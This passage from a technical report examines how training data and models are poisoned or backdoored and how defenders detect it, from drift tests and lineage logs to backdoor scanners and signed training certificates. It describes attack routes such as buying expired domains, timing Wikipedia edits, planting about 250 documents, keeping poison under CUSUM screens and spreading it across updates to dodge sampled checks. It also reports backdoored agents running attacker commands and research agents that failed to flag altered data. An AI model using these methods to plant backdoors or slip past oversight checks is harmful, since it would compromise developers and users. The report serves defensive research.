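A comparison with a fixed baseline would reveal the change long before then. Databricks can compare data with the previous period or with a reference table that the customer chooses. The drawback of a fixed baseline is that after a legitimate change, such as adding a language or revising the labelling instructions, every batch will differ from the baseline until someone replaces it. Before replacing it, the company should find out why the data have changed, or the attacker's labels will become part of the new baseline.

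### Lineage and access records

When a test finds a change, an investigator needs to know where the data came from. Lineage records link each output to its inputs. OpenLineage, an open standard for these records, describes each step by its datasets, the job that processes them, and the run, which is one execution of that job. A record might show that Tuesday's run of a cleaning job read a table of raw web pages and wrote a table of filtered ones.

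According to Databricks' *Lineage system tables reference*, the company's platform records the source and target tables for each event, the job or notebook (an interactive document containing code) involved, the time, and the user or service account responsible. An investigator can use these records to trace a suspicious table back to the step where the data went wrong. They can then trace forwards from that step to find other tables that may contain the same bad data and, if the models are registered, which models used those tables.

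These records cover only some reads and writes because the platform creates a record only when it can infer the connection. For example, the column-level records omit values typed directly into a column because they have no source table. According to Databricks' *Lineage in Unity Catalog*, renaming a table also breaks its recorded history, and some ways of starting a job leave no link to the run. Lineage also cannot prove that a file has stayed the same since a job wrote it, which is the purpose of hashes and signed manifests.

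The storage system can keep its own records of which account read or wrote which file. These would cover some of what lineage misses, but the large cloud providers mostly leave them off. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, by default records only events that create, modify or delete resources such as storage buckets, which hold files. Its security guidance *WKLD.07* notes that this leaves out reads and writes of individual files, and advises customers to log them for buckets with sensitive data. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says data access logs are off by default, except for BigQuery, because they can be quite large.

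The cost of logging is a serious obstacle at the scale of a training cluster. AWS charges $0.10 per 100,000 logged reads or writes. A petabyte of one-megabyte files contains a billion files, so logging a single read of the whole dataset costs $1,000, before the customer pays to store or analyse the records. If researchers start 100 jobs a day that each read the whole dataset once, logging costs $100,000 a day.

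Packing the data into one-gigabyte files would cut the cost of logging a full read to about $1, if each file takes one request. But each log record would then refer to a file containing thousands of documents, so an investigator could not tell from the log which of them an attacker had changed. Logging every write and only selected reads is probably better, because tampering with stored data requires a write, and a training dataset has far fewer writes than reads. Logging some reads is still important for detecting theft, since an intruder can copy data just by reading it.

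### Joining quality alerts with access records

A write by an unfamiliar account or a shift in labels is weak evidence of an attack on its own, but the two together deserve prompt attention. For example, a service account might write at 2 a.m. to a label table it has never changed before, and at 6 a.m. a drift test might find that the share of "safe" labels has risen by four percentage points since the previous day.

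The drift alert gives the table, the column and the period. An analyst or a SIEM rule can use these to search the lineage records for every write to the table and to the tables that feed it. The records name the responsible account, and the security logs show where it logged in from and whether it has written to the table before. The analyst then checks the scheduler for a job that explains the write. If the storage log contains a write with no lineage record, someone may have bypassed the usual tools, but lineage records have gaps, so an innocent job can look the same. If the write is hostile, the lineage records also show which later tables and training runs the company needs to examine.

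Joining the two signals reduces the number of alerts, as grouping does for ordinary intrusions. On a normal day, a company with 5,000 tables might see drift in 1% of them and writes from unfamiliar accounts in 0.5%, which makes 50 alerts of one kind and 25 of the other. If the two were independent, both would affect the same table only once every four days on average. In practice they will coincide more often, because a new labelling supplier, for example, brings both a new account and different labels. There seem to be no published measurements of how well such a join works.

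The join does not help against a contractor who uses a valid account to mislabel data, because the write looks normal. The access records can still show who made the changes, but something in the data has to prompt someone to check them.

In most companies, the way teams are organised is a bigger obstacle to this join than the technology. Data engineers run the quality tools to keep products working, while the security operations centre runs the SIEM to find intruders. The two teams have different permissions and different ideas of what is urgent. Databricks' *Alerts for anomaly detection* explains that quality alerts go to the users and destinations selected in each rule, so a security team sees them only if someone includes it. By default, only account administrators can open the table of results for the whole platform.

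Security monitoring may not cover the relevant logs either. Expel, which runs security monitoring for other businesses, does not use Google Cloud's data access logs to detect attacks, but its analysts can consult them when investigating an alert from another source. If a customer relies on this service alone, an unusual write to a training dataset would not raise an alert by itself.

When the teams work separately, each can reach a reasonable but wrong conclusion. The data engineer sees four points of drift, assumes that the labelling instructions have changed, and clicks "Not an issue". In Databricks' tool for late or missing data, that button marks the table as healthy for seven days. The security analyst sees an unfamiliar account writing to a table and assumes that a researcher has started a new project. Either might have investigated further if they had seen the other's alert.

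## Why poisoned training data is hard to find, from 2018 to 2026

Drift tests compare whole batches of data, so an attacker who alters 250 texts among ten million barely changes their results. Defenders can also examine each item separately, or examine the model trained on the data. Researchers have tried both approaches since the late 2010s, mostly to find backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen trigger. The model could be a chatbot, an image classifier or one of a security team's own detectors.

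Suppose an attacker adds some photographs of stop signs to the training data for a self-driving car. Each sign has a small yellow sticker, and each photograph is labelled "speed limit". The trained model still recognises ordinary stop signs, so it passes the usual tests, but it is likely to misread any stop sign that has the trigger, a yellow sticker.

### Early detectors for labelled data

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry used the poisoned model to find the poisoned training data. Before an image classifier assigns a label, it converts the image into a long list of numbers, called a representation. A model that has learned the backdoor responds strongly to the sticker, so stickered stop signs tend to have different representations from real speed limit signs.

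The defender trains a model on the suspect data. For each label, the defender takes the model's representations of all the images with that label, subtracts their average, and finds the direction in which they vary most. An image's score is the square of its distance from the average along that direction. The defender removes the images with the highest scores, taking out one and a half times as many as the attacker could plausibly have poisoned to be safe, and trains a new model on the rest. In tests on small pictures of animals and vehicles, with poisoned images equal to 5% or 10% of those with one label, the method removed all or nearly all of the poison in most cases.

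It works only if there is enough poison to change the direction of greatest variation. Let ε be the poisoned share of a category, Δ the distance between the average poisoned representation and the average clean one, and σ² the largest variance of the clean representations in any direction. Mixing the two groups adds this much variance along the line between their averages:

ε(1 − ε)Δ²

Roughly, the line stands out from natural variation if this amount exceeds σ², so Δ has to be more than σ / √(ε(1 − ε)). That threshold is about 4.6 standard deviations when ε is 5%, and about 630 for 250 poisoned items in 100 million. The paper's theorem is stricter by a constant factor, but it depends on ε in much the same way.

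Bryant Chen and colleagues at IBM published a related method in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). They reasoned that the model labels real signs "speed limit" based on the features of a speed limit sign, but gives poisoned images the same label based on the features of a stop sign and a sticker. The images with that label should therefore form two groups in the model's last hidden layer, the stage just before it outputs a label.

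Their software records the activations (the outputs) of that layer for every image with a given label, compresses them to about ten numbers each, and divides them into two clusters. It always produces two clusters, even when the data are clean, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Clean categories tend to split fairly evenly, so a small, compact cluster is suspicious. The defender can also train a new model without that cluster and check how it labels the removed images. If it labels them as stop signs, someone probably gave them false labels. The IBM team found that the method also worked on film reviews, after they had added a made-up signature to positive reviews and labelled them negative.

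Both methods need labelled categories, a model already trained on the suspect data, and enough poison in one category to form a visible group. These conditions are reasonable for a collection of traffic sign images, but they rarely hold for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in text from billions of web pages. Those pages have no category labels, and training a model just to inspect its data could cost millions of dollars.

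### Changing public data after indexing

An attacker also needs a way to get poisoned data into a training set. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. By the time of the download, some of the web domains on the list have expired, and anyone can buy them and put different pictures at the old addresses. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that in 2022 an attacker could have taken control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images, for $60.

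Volunteers usually remove vandalism from Wikipedia quickly, but many developers train on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia produces on a predictable schedule. A malicious edit made just before the snapshot reaches an article stays in the training data, even if a volunteer reverses it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter about 6.5% of English articles in this way.

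As with the fake product reviews, the developer's logs would look normal in both cases. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can show that an image has changed since the publisher indexed it. But websites often resize or compress their images, which also changes the hash, so a developer who rejects every mismatch will lose many harmless images. Hashes also can't detect material that was already malicious when the publisher indexed it.

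### How few documents a backdoor needs

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training dataset grows (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make larger datasets harder to poison.

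The researchers pretrained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest had more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each containing some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and a run of random tokens, to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

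The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up about 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's, or about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens. The number of documents therefore mattered much more than their share of the data, at least in models of up to 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

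A model that produces gibberish is a nuisance but not especially dangerous. The pretraining experiments did not show that 250 documents could plant harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety rules. They also did not show that a backdoor from pretraining would survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe. In separate tests, the researchers did teach models to comply with harmful requests, but they put the poison in the fine-tuning data, the much smaller set of examples used to adapt a finished model.

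In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from poisoned documents. The poisoned documents were meant to plant a backdoor that would make an agent run a command of the attacker's choice. They then trained each model to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer, using only clean data that included examples of safe answers.

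The backdoor survived in all three models and was strongest in the largest. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the figure was 10.5%. The 92.7% result required about 100 million poisoned tokens, compared with 420,000 in the 2025 study. With about 500,000 poisoned tokens, the attack still worked some of the time.

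Many of the poisoned documents were ordinary technical prose, so a filter could not identify them by format. Normal tests did not reveal the backdoor either. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model, and the poisoned agents almost never issued the command when the trigger was absent.

### What a filter can remove

Suppose a developer has 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents but wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The filter catches 225 poisoned documents and flags about a million clean ones, so only about 0.02% of its flags are correct. This is Axelsson's base-rate problem again, with a base rate eight times lower than in the example of 20 hostile records in a million. For half its flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 440,000 clean documents.

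The developer can discard all the flagged documents without reading them, whereas a security analyst who dismisses an alert unread may leave an intruder in the network. Reading the documents at one minute each would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person. Discarding them would remove about 1% of the data, which is an acceptable loss because developers routinely discard much more than this when they remove duplicates and badly written pages. Only 25 poisoned documents would remain, and in the 2025 study even 100 were not reliably enough for the attack to work.

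The attacker can respond by planting more documents. Of 2,500 planted documents, 250 will get through the same filter. In general, an attacker who needs n documents to get through a filter with recall r has to plant n / (1 − r).

| Documents planted | Left after 90% recall | Left after 99% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25 | 2 or 3 |
| 2,500 | 250 | 25 |
| 25,000 | 2,500 | 250 |

A good filter therefore makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. An attacker can easily generate 25,000 documents with a language model, but must also place them on pages the developer will crawl. Putting them all on one website may set off a volume check or a drift test for that site, and spreading them over hundreds of sites takes more work.

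The calculation assumes that recall stays at 90%, but an attacker who can obtain the filter, or one like it, can rewrite each document until it passes. A filter that looks for unusual text will probably also discard a disproportionate share of rare languages and specialised technical writing, so removing that 1% of clean documents may do more harm than removing a random 1%.

Detecting only part of an attack also helps less here than in intrusion detection. An analyst who properly investigates one of an intruder's records may uncover the whole intrusion, but a filter can catch 90% of the poisoned documents and still miss enough to create a backdoor. The developer can partly make up for this by recording where each document came from and having someone read a small sample of those flagged. If one proves to be poisoned, the developer can remove everything else from the same source.

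### Filters and screens tested in 2026

Measured recall has been much lower than 90%. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested ten filter configurations on examples contributed by the public for fine-tuning. They mixed 5,040 clean examples with 100 poisoned ones meant to make the fine-tuned model repeat other contributors' questions. Nine configurations applied one of three anomaly detectors to the questions alone, the answers alone, or both together. The tenth used a language model to judge the quality of each example.

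The best of the ten configurations caught 39% of the poisoned examples (its recall), and 37% of the examples it flagged were poisoned (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines precision P and recall r as 2Pr / (P + r), was 0.378, where a perfect detector scores 1. Five configurations found nothing. The language model's precision was 1.7%, slightly lower than the 1.9% expected from picking examples at random.

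The detectors probably did badly because the poison consisted of maths problems, their answers, and requests to write such a problem, none of which would look out of place in a collection of maths exercises. Sommer and Paxson objected to anomaly detection because much unusual network traffic is harmless. This dataset posed the reverse problem, since much of its harmful data looked ordinary.

The best detector's false-positive rate was roughly 1.3%, close to the 1% in the example above, but its recall was less than half of the example's. If the same recall applied to pretraining data, an attacker who needed 250 poisoned documents to survive filtering would have to plant only about 410. The recall may differ there, since this was a different kind of attack on a much smaller dataset. But poison made up nearly 2% of this dataset, so it should have been far easier to find than 250 documents in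 100 million.

Language models with more freedom to investigate have also missed poisoned data. In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) asked AI agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to research questions such as whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. The agents could search public repositories for data, and the researchers had arranged for them to find an altered dataset with a misleading description. The agents were to analyse this data rather than train on it, but they still had to judge whether to trust it.

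In 450 runs, the agents retrieved the altered dataset 84% of the time and flagged it in only 6% of runs. Almost half the runs ended with a false conclusion and no warning. Prompts asking for more critical analysis reduced false conclusions but did not help the agents recognise the manipulation.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave some agents a procedure for checking where data came from. It warned them about poisoning and told them to look for papers that cited the dataset, check signs of its reputation such as downloads, look for statistical anomalies, and compare it with related datasets. Detection rose to 77%. None of these runs ended with an unqualified false conclusion, although the agents still used the altered data in 40% of these runs. Telling agents to be honest and rigorous scientists raised detection to only 31%.

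The most useful clues were disagreement with other datasets and simple statistical oddities, such as impossible values. An AI developer could run similar checks on a dataset it buys or downloads. These checks would be less useful for individual web pages, which often have no comparable source. The developer would also need to know how often the checks reject genuine data.

Sequential screens look for many small changes that add up. A common one is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. At each step t, the software measures an error x, subtracts an allowance k for normal error, and adds the result to a running total S:

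S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + x(t) − k)

CUSUM raises an alert when the running total S exceeds a limit. One error slightly above the allowance has little effect, but a long series of them will eventually push S over the limit. CUSUM can therefore catch a slow rise that a comparison with the past seven days would miss.

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tested a CUSUM-style screen on training data for world models, which predict how a robot or simulated body will move. The screen used the distance between the recorded movement and the prediction of a clean reference model. The attacker could alter up to 10% of 5,000 records. In a task where a robot arm pushes an object, the screen caught 40% of the poison when the changes were crude, with a false-positive rate of 6%. Its AUC, the probability of ranking a random poisoned case above a random clean one,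 was 0.864.

The researchers then chose changes that stayed close to the reference model's normal prediction errors. The AUC fell to 0.509, barely better than chance, and the screen caught only 8% of the poison. In a second task it caught 10% at a false-positive rate of 10%, no better than flagging records at random. They also tried a defence that repeatedly discards the records with the largest errors during training. This made the damage worse, perhaps because the poison caused it to remove clean records.

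Staying hidden limited the damage, however. Across 12 tasks, the stealthy attack lowered the model's average score by between 4% and 25%, and attacks that put less weight on avoiding detection could do more harm. In the main tests, the attacker also had full knowledge of the model, which an outsider would not usually have. The tests did not involve language models, so the exact figures may not apply to them. But any screen that measures distance from normal has the same weakness, because an attacker who knows what it measures can keep that distance small.

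### Checking the finished model

Despite these failures, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that a review of the training set caught signs of a hidden loyalty that tests of the finished model missed. However, their samples were very small, and at least 3% of the data was poisoned.

Backdoors are hard to find by testing a finished model because the tester doesn't know the trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word triggers, far too many to try. Someone with the model weights can look for other evidence of a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) described a scanner that does this without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

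The scanner uses three properties that the researchers found in backdoored models:

- The model pays attention to the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes much less random.
- It tends to memorise the poisoned examples. When the researchers prompted it with only the special markers that structure a chat, it often reproduced fragments of those examples, including the trigger.
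- Part of the trigger, or a slightly wrong version, is often enough to activate the backdoor.

The scanner first gets the model to produce memorised text, then picks out short strings that might be triggers. It inserts these into prompts and ranks them by their effect on the model's attention and output. The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because an approximate one often works. It also doesn't need to train the model further, which reduces the computation required.

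Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output and flagged none of 13 clean models. The clean sample is small, and a scanner with a true false-positive rate of 20% would still flag none of the 13 about one time in 18. A company that checks a few dozen downloaded models a year might tolerate even that rate, since engineers could examine each flagged model more closely, but a public repository with hundreds of thousands of models would need a far lower one.

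The scanner is weaker when the hidden behaviour varies, as in a model that writes different insecure code each time. In such tests, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models. It also relies on the model reproducing some of its poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined this assumption with a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. The experiment tested random sampling, not Microsoft's complete scanner, but it suggests that a trigger based on meaning may appear in a model's output less often than a fixed string.

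A security team that can detect when a backdoor activates may not need to find its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites research on linear probes, which are simple formulas applied to a model's internal activations as it runs. In models that researchers had deliberately backdoored, probes detected that the model was about to misbehave with an AUC above 0.99, even when built without using the trigger. A developer could send a probe's output to the SIEM like any other telemetry. Most of the resulting alerts could be false alarms, because a gateway may handle millions of harmless requests for each one that contains a trigger.

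Two Microsoft publications from November 2026 added to the places where defenders might look for poisoning. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that attacks on post-training, the stage after pretraining, can use poisoned datasets and checkpoints to make coding agents run malicious code. A team that filters its own data carefully but starts from someone else's checkpoint would still be exposed.

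Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor created without poisoned data. Editing fewer than ten neurons turned a capable agent into a "sleeper agent", a model whose harmful behaviour stays dormant until triggered. Reviewing the training set could not reveal such a change. Microsoft reports that frontier AI agents can spot the abnormal edits in the weights. If the developer has a trusted hash of the original weights, comparing hashes will also show that the weights have changed, but not what the change does.

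### Backdoors that no practical test can find

These detectors all rely on some trace that a backdoor happens to leave. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that, under certain assumptions, a backdoor does not have to leave one. In their scenario, a customer pays an outside firm to train a classifier, such as a model that approves or refuses loans, and the firm secretly adds a backdoor.

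Their most general result uses digital signatures. A signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but anyone with the matching public key can verify it. The firm trains an honest model, then adds a component that checks whether tiny details of the input, such as the last digits of some numbers, form a valid signature of the rest. If they do, the model gives the answer the firm wants. The firm can therefore get any loan approved by negligibly changing the application.

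A customer without the secret key can test the model on as many applications as time allows. To find even one on which it differs from the honest model, the customer would have to forge a signature. More formally, let T be any efficient test that can only send inputs to a model and read its answers. Then the difference

|Pr(T accepts the honest model) − Pr(T accepts the backdoored model)|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the secret key gets longer. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which much of internet security already takes for granted. But it covers only customers who cannot look inside the model. Someone who can inspect it might notice the component that checks signatures.

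For some simpler models, the researchers proved that even full access does not reveal a backdoor. One is random Fourier features, in which the model's first layer consists of fixed random numbers and training adjusts only what comes after it. The firm draws those numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a hidden pattern. Even a customer who has all the weights and the training data cannot tell them from correctly drawn ones without solving continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. The researchers gave a similar construction for a small neural network, based on a different hardness assumption. They did not prove that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in the weights of a large language model.

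In all these constructions, the attacker controls the training, or at least the random numbers used in it. Someone who can only post web pages for a crawler to collect has much less control, so the theorem does not show that poisoned data can produce an undetectable backdoor. The theorem is also compatible with Microsoft's results, because ordinary training on poisoned examples may leave traces that a cryptographic construction avoids.

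The theorem matters most to a company that downloads a model or pays someone else to train it. If the company can only query the model, no efficient test can guarantee that it has no backdoor. A scanner that examines the weights may find many real backdoors, but a clean result is weak evidence that a model has none if its supplier had the skill and motive to hide one. For stronger assurance, the company has to check the training process itself, including the source of its random numbers.

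## Proving which data and weights were used, from 2023

Filters and scanners try to detect harmful data or weights. A developer can also record exactly which data and weights it has approved, then check later that nobody has changed them. This check can reveal a change to a single letter, and the developer does not need to know what a poisoned document looks like. The tools for protecting stored files this way are decades old. Since 2023, researchers have been working on the harder problem of proving which data a finished model learned from.

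### One altered file

Suppose a dataset of labelled conversations consists of 20,000 files. A program computes a hash of each file using a standard method such as SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit number. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The program lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, and the engineer who approved the dataset signs the manifest with a secret key.

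On Wednesday an intruder takes over a service account and changes 40 labels in one file from "unsafe" to "safe", far too few for a drift test to detect. On Thursday a training job starts. Before using any data, it verifies the signature on the manifest, hashes every file again and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. One hash doesn't match, so the job stops and sends an alert naming the file. The security operations centre searches the storage logs for writes to that file since Monday and finds the service account.

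The intruder could also have put the new hash in the manifest, but then the signature would fail. A better plan would be to restore last month's dataset along with last month's manifest. If the engineer has since removed some bad data, this brings it back, and every hash and signature is still valid. To prevent this, the developer can record each new manifest in an append-only log, in which every entry includes a hash of the one before:

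h(i) = H(h(i − 1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function and h(i) is the hash of entry i. The training job accepts only the latest manifest in the log. Altering an old entry changes every hash after it. An intruder who controls the log could still delete its last entries or rebuild the whole chain, so the developer should keep a copy of the latest hash on a system with different permissions.

Checkpoints can have the same protection. Each time the cluster saves one, it signs a record containing the hash of the weights, the hash of the previous checkpoint, the manifest and the version of the training code. A job that resumes training checks this record first, as do the model registry and the machines that serve customers. If someone swaps the weights in storage between two of these stages, the next check fails.

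These checks mostly avoid the base-rate problem. An unchanged file always gives the same hash, so harmless alerts occur only when someone changes a file for a good reason but forgets to sign a new manifest. A hurried research team may trigger many such alerts, but each concerns a definite change that somebody can usually explain. The main drawback is having to read all the data. If 1,000 machines each hash a gigabyte a second, a petabyte takes about 17 minutes.

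### What governments ask operators to do

The main official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with CISA (the US civilian cybersecurity agency), the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies ask operators to hash their data, sign the original version, and have anyone who later changes the data sign the change. The signatures should use methods that resist quantum computers. A permanent edit, even cropping an image, should create a new entry in a signed, append-only database. The operator should verify the database's certificate at each training run and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole database.

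That is strict but probably worthwhile, because a check before training wastes little computing time. Append-only storage is harder to reconcile with the need to delete data, which the agencies acknowledge. One solution is to delete a file's contents but keep its hash in the log.

For datasets that consist of web addresses, the agencies want the publisher to attach a hash to each item and the downloader to discard anything that doesn't match. This would stop someone who buys an expired domain from swapping in other content, though it would also reject some harmless images. For sites such as Wikipedia, they suggest taking snapshots of pages in random order, or freezing edits long enough for volunteers to review them.

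A page collected by ordinary web crawling has no approved original to compare it with. A news site may legitimately rewrite a story six times in a day. The agencies suggest accepting an item only if it appears on many sites, which makes poisoning harder but would exclude most of what is worth reading on the web. They advise organisations that can't vet crawled data not to use it for now, but few developers of large language models could follow that advice. A developer can at least hash each page on arrival, so that any later change to the stored copy can be detected.

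The agencies' advice on recognising an attack is less convincing. They say that a slow change in a model's performance is more likely to be natural drift, and an abrupt one more likely to be an attack. An attacker could exploit that assumption by changing labels gradually.

### The first proofs of training data

A valid manifest shows which files were in storage when the job started, but not that the job trained on exactly those files. An insider could add data after the check, or train on a different dataset and attach the approved manifest to the result.

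*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defined the task of proving which data produced a model's weights. A "prover" trains a model and gives a "verifier" the data, the code and the checkpoints. The verifier then has to decide whether that data produced those weights. It could find out by repeating the whole training run, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

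Their first tool prevents the prover from finishing a run and then searching for an innocent dataset that would explain the weights. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order. The prover must derive both from a seed s, computed from the data itself:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the items of data, and r is a number the prover picks so that it can repeat an experiment with a different seed. Changing one bit of one item produces an unrelated seed, and so a completely different order.

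The second tool relies on the fact that a model does unusually well on data it has just seen. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. For an item d and a checkpoint W, the verifier computes:

M(d, W) = average loss on held-back data − loss on d

If the prover is honest, M is on average highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on that part of the data. Invented checkpoints lack this pattern. Testing 1% of the data this way takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original run. If part of the run looks suspicious, the verifier can repeat just that part and compare the weights.

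The researchers tested this on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. The checks exposed a training history that combined two different runs, and another with made-up checkpoints in the middle. Secretly added data was harder to find, because the verifier can't test for memorisation of texts it doesn't know about. Large additions showed up as a jump in the weights, and retraining confirmed them. The smallest addition they tested was 5% of one segment of the run, or about 25 million tokens, which is nearly 60 times the amount of poison in the 250 documents used in the 2025 study. Choi and colleagues state that their method can't detect inserted backdoors.

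It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because nobody knows the data from those attempts in advance. And the verifier has to see the developer's data, code and weights, which a security team most wants to keep inside the organisation.

### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a system that addresses several of these weaknesses. The system records every step of training as it happens and repeats a random sample of the steps. Liu and Sharma designed it to make published research easier to trust, but an AI developer could use it to check whether an intruder or an employee has interfered with a training run.

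The trainer is the program that trains the model. The prover runs beside it on the same machines and writes a certificate, which the verifier reads elsewhere. The design assumes that the trainer is malicious and controls the machine's memory and storage. It also assumes that any part of the prover may be helping the trainer, except a small sealed program inside the prover that does the hashing and signing.

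Training proceeds in updates. In each one, the model processes a batch of data and adjusts its weights. For every update, the system does the following:

1. It records fingerprints of the current weights and of the optimiser state (the running averages that the training method keeps), along with a hash of the batch.
2. The trainer carries out the update, and the system records fingerprints of the result.
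3. The sealed program computes a random-looking number from those records and secret material. In about 1% of cases, the number selects the update for checking. By then the trainer has already committed itself to a result.
4. For a selected update, the system restores the earlier state, repeats the update with the declared data and compares the outcome.
5. It signs the record, links it to the previous one by a hash, and discards the signing key. Each key signs only one record.

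The verifier checks the signatures and the chain, and that each update starts from the state where the last one ended. It also checks the results of the repeated updates and whether the finished weights match the certificate, all without having to retrain anything.

Hashing billions of weights at every update would be slow, so the system multiplies each weight matrix θ by a fixed, narrow matrix Q and hashes the much smaller product θQ. If Q has l columns, hiding a change to a row of θ requires altering at least l + 1 numbers in that row, because altering fewer always changes the product.

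Liu and Sharma tested three attacks while checking 1% of updates. The attacker inserted undeclared text, left out declared text, or replaced declared text with undeclared text. When the attacker altered as much text as earlier research had found sufficient for poisoning, the system caught all three attacks almost every time. The 2023 method could not reliably detect insertion.

Checking 1% can be enough because an attacker has to escape every check. If each altered item has an independent probability p of being checked, the chance of catching at least one of k alterations is:

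1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1% and k at 250, this is 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92%. One failed check rejects the whole run. An abandoned run counts as a failure, so the attacker can't keep restarting until the sample misses every alteration. Without that rule, an attacker with 250 alterations would succeed about once in every 12 attempts.

In this system, however, the item is a whole update and not a document. An update can process hundreds of documents, so the result depends on how the attacker spreads the poison:

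| Updates altered | Chance of detection, checking 1% | Chance of detection, checking 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 50 | 39% | 99% |
| 250 | 92% | Over 99.9% |

The tests spread the alterations evenly through the run, which is the easiest case for the system. The GPT-2 run in the 2023 paper used batches of 491,520 tokens, so all 250 documents from the 2025 study would have fitted into one update and had a 99% chance of escaping detection. A model might not learn a lasting backdoor from a single update, but an attacker could spread the documents over ten or twenty. To catch such an attack, the developer would have to check many more updates.

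The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the test results because it also covers an attacker who changes the weights without changing θQ. Against such an attacker, the proof relies on comparing one randomly chosen weight in each checked update, so someone who altered a tenth of the weights would have only a 0.1% chance of being caught per altered update. Liu and Sharma tried to build such an attack on a model with 100 million parameters, and the fingerprint still revealed every altered model they reported, though someone else may find a better attack.

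In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model on two processors, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. At that upper limit, a 30-day run could take nearly 36 days. The extra time would be expensive for a company renting thousands of processors, but the overhead at that scale is unknown.

In return, the developer gets a searchable record. The certificate contains hashes of every passage above a set length, so if someone discovers a poisoned document a year later, the security team can look up whether a given model trained on it. Lineage records can usually narrow the search only to a table or file.

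### Approved data can still be harmful

None of these methods can detect data that was already harmful when the developer declared it. If a crawler collects 250 poisoned pages before an engineer signs the manifest, every hash will match, every repeated update will give the expected result, and the certificate will correctly show that the model trained on the declared data, including the poisoned pages. Developers therefore still need content filters, even if those filters have poor recall.

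Developers who adapt another company's model can prove what they added to the starting weights, but Liu and Sharma make no claim about what those weights already contained.

Signatures don't protect against an intruder who steals an engineer's signing key. The intruder can alter a file, sign a new manifest and add it to the log, and the training job will accept it. Requiring two people to sign makes this harder. The attack still leaves a log entry that the engineer didn't make, so the SIEM should treat each signature as an event and compare it with the engineer's logins and approved changes.

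Training Witnesses limits the damage from a stolen key by using each key only once. But it depends on the sealed program, which runs on a machine that the attacker may control. The researchers protected the program by scrambling its code, then gave an AI agent, Kimi K3, eight hours to forge a certificate, and it failed. They had no professional security audit, and one agent working for eight hours is a light test for a system meant to withstand a well-funded attacker. A cryptographic proof could replace the scrambled program, but would be slower.

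### Tampering below the software

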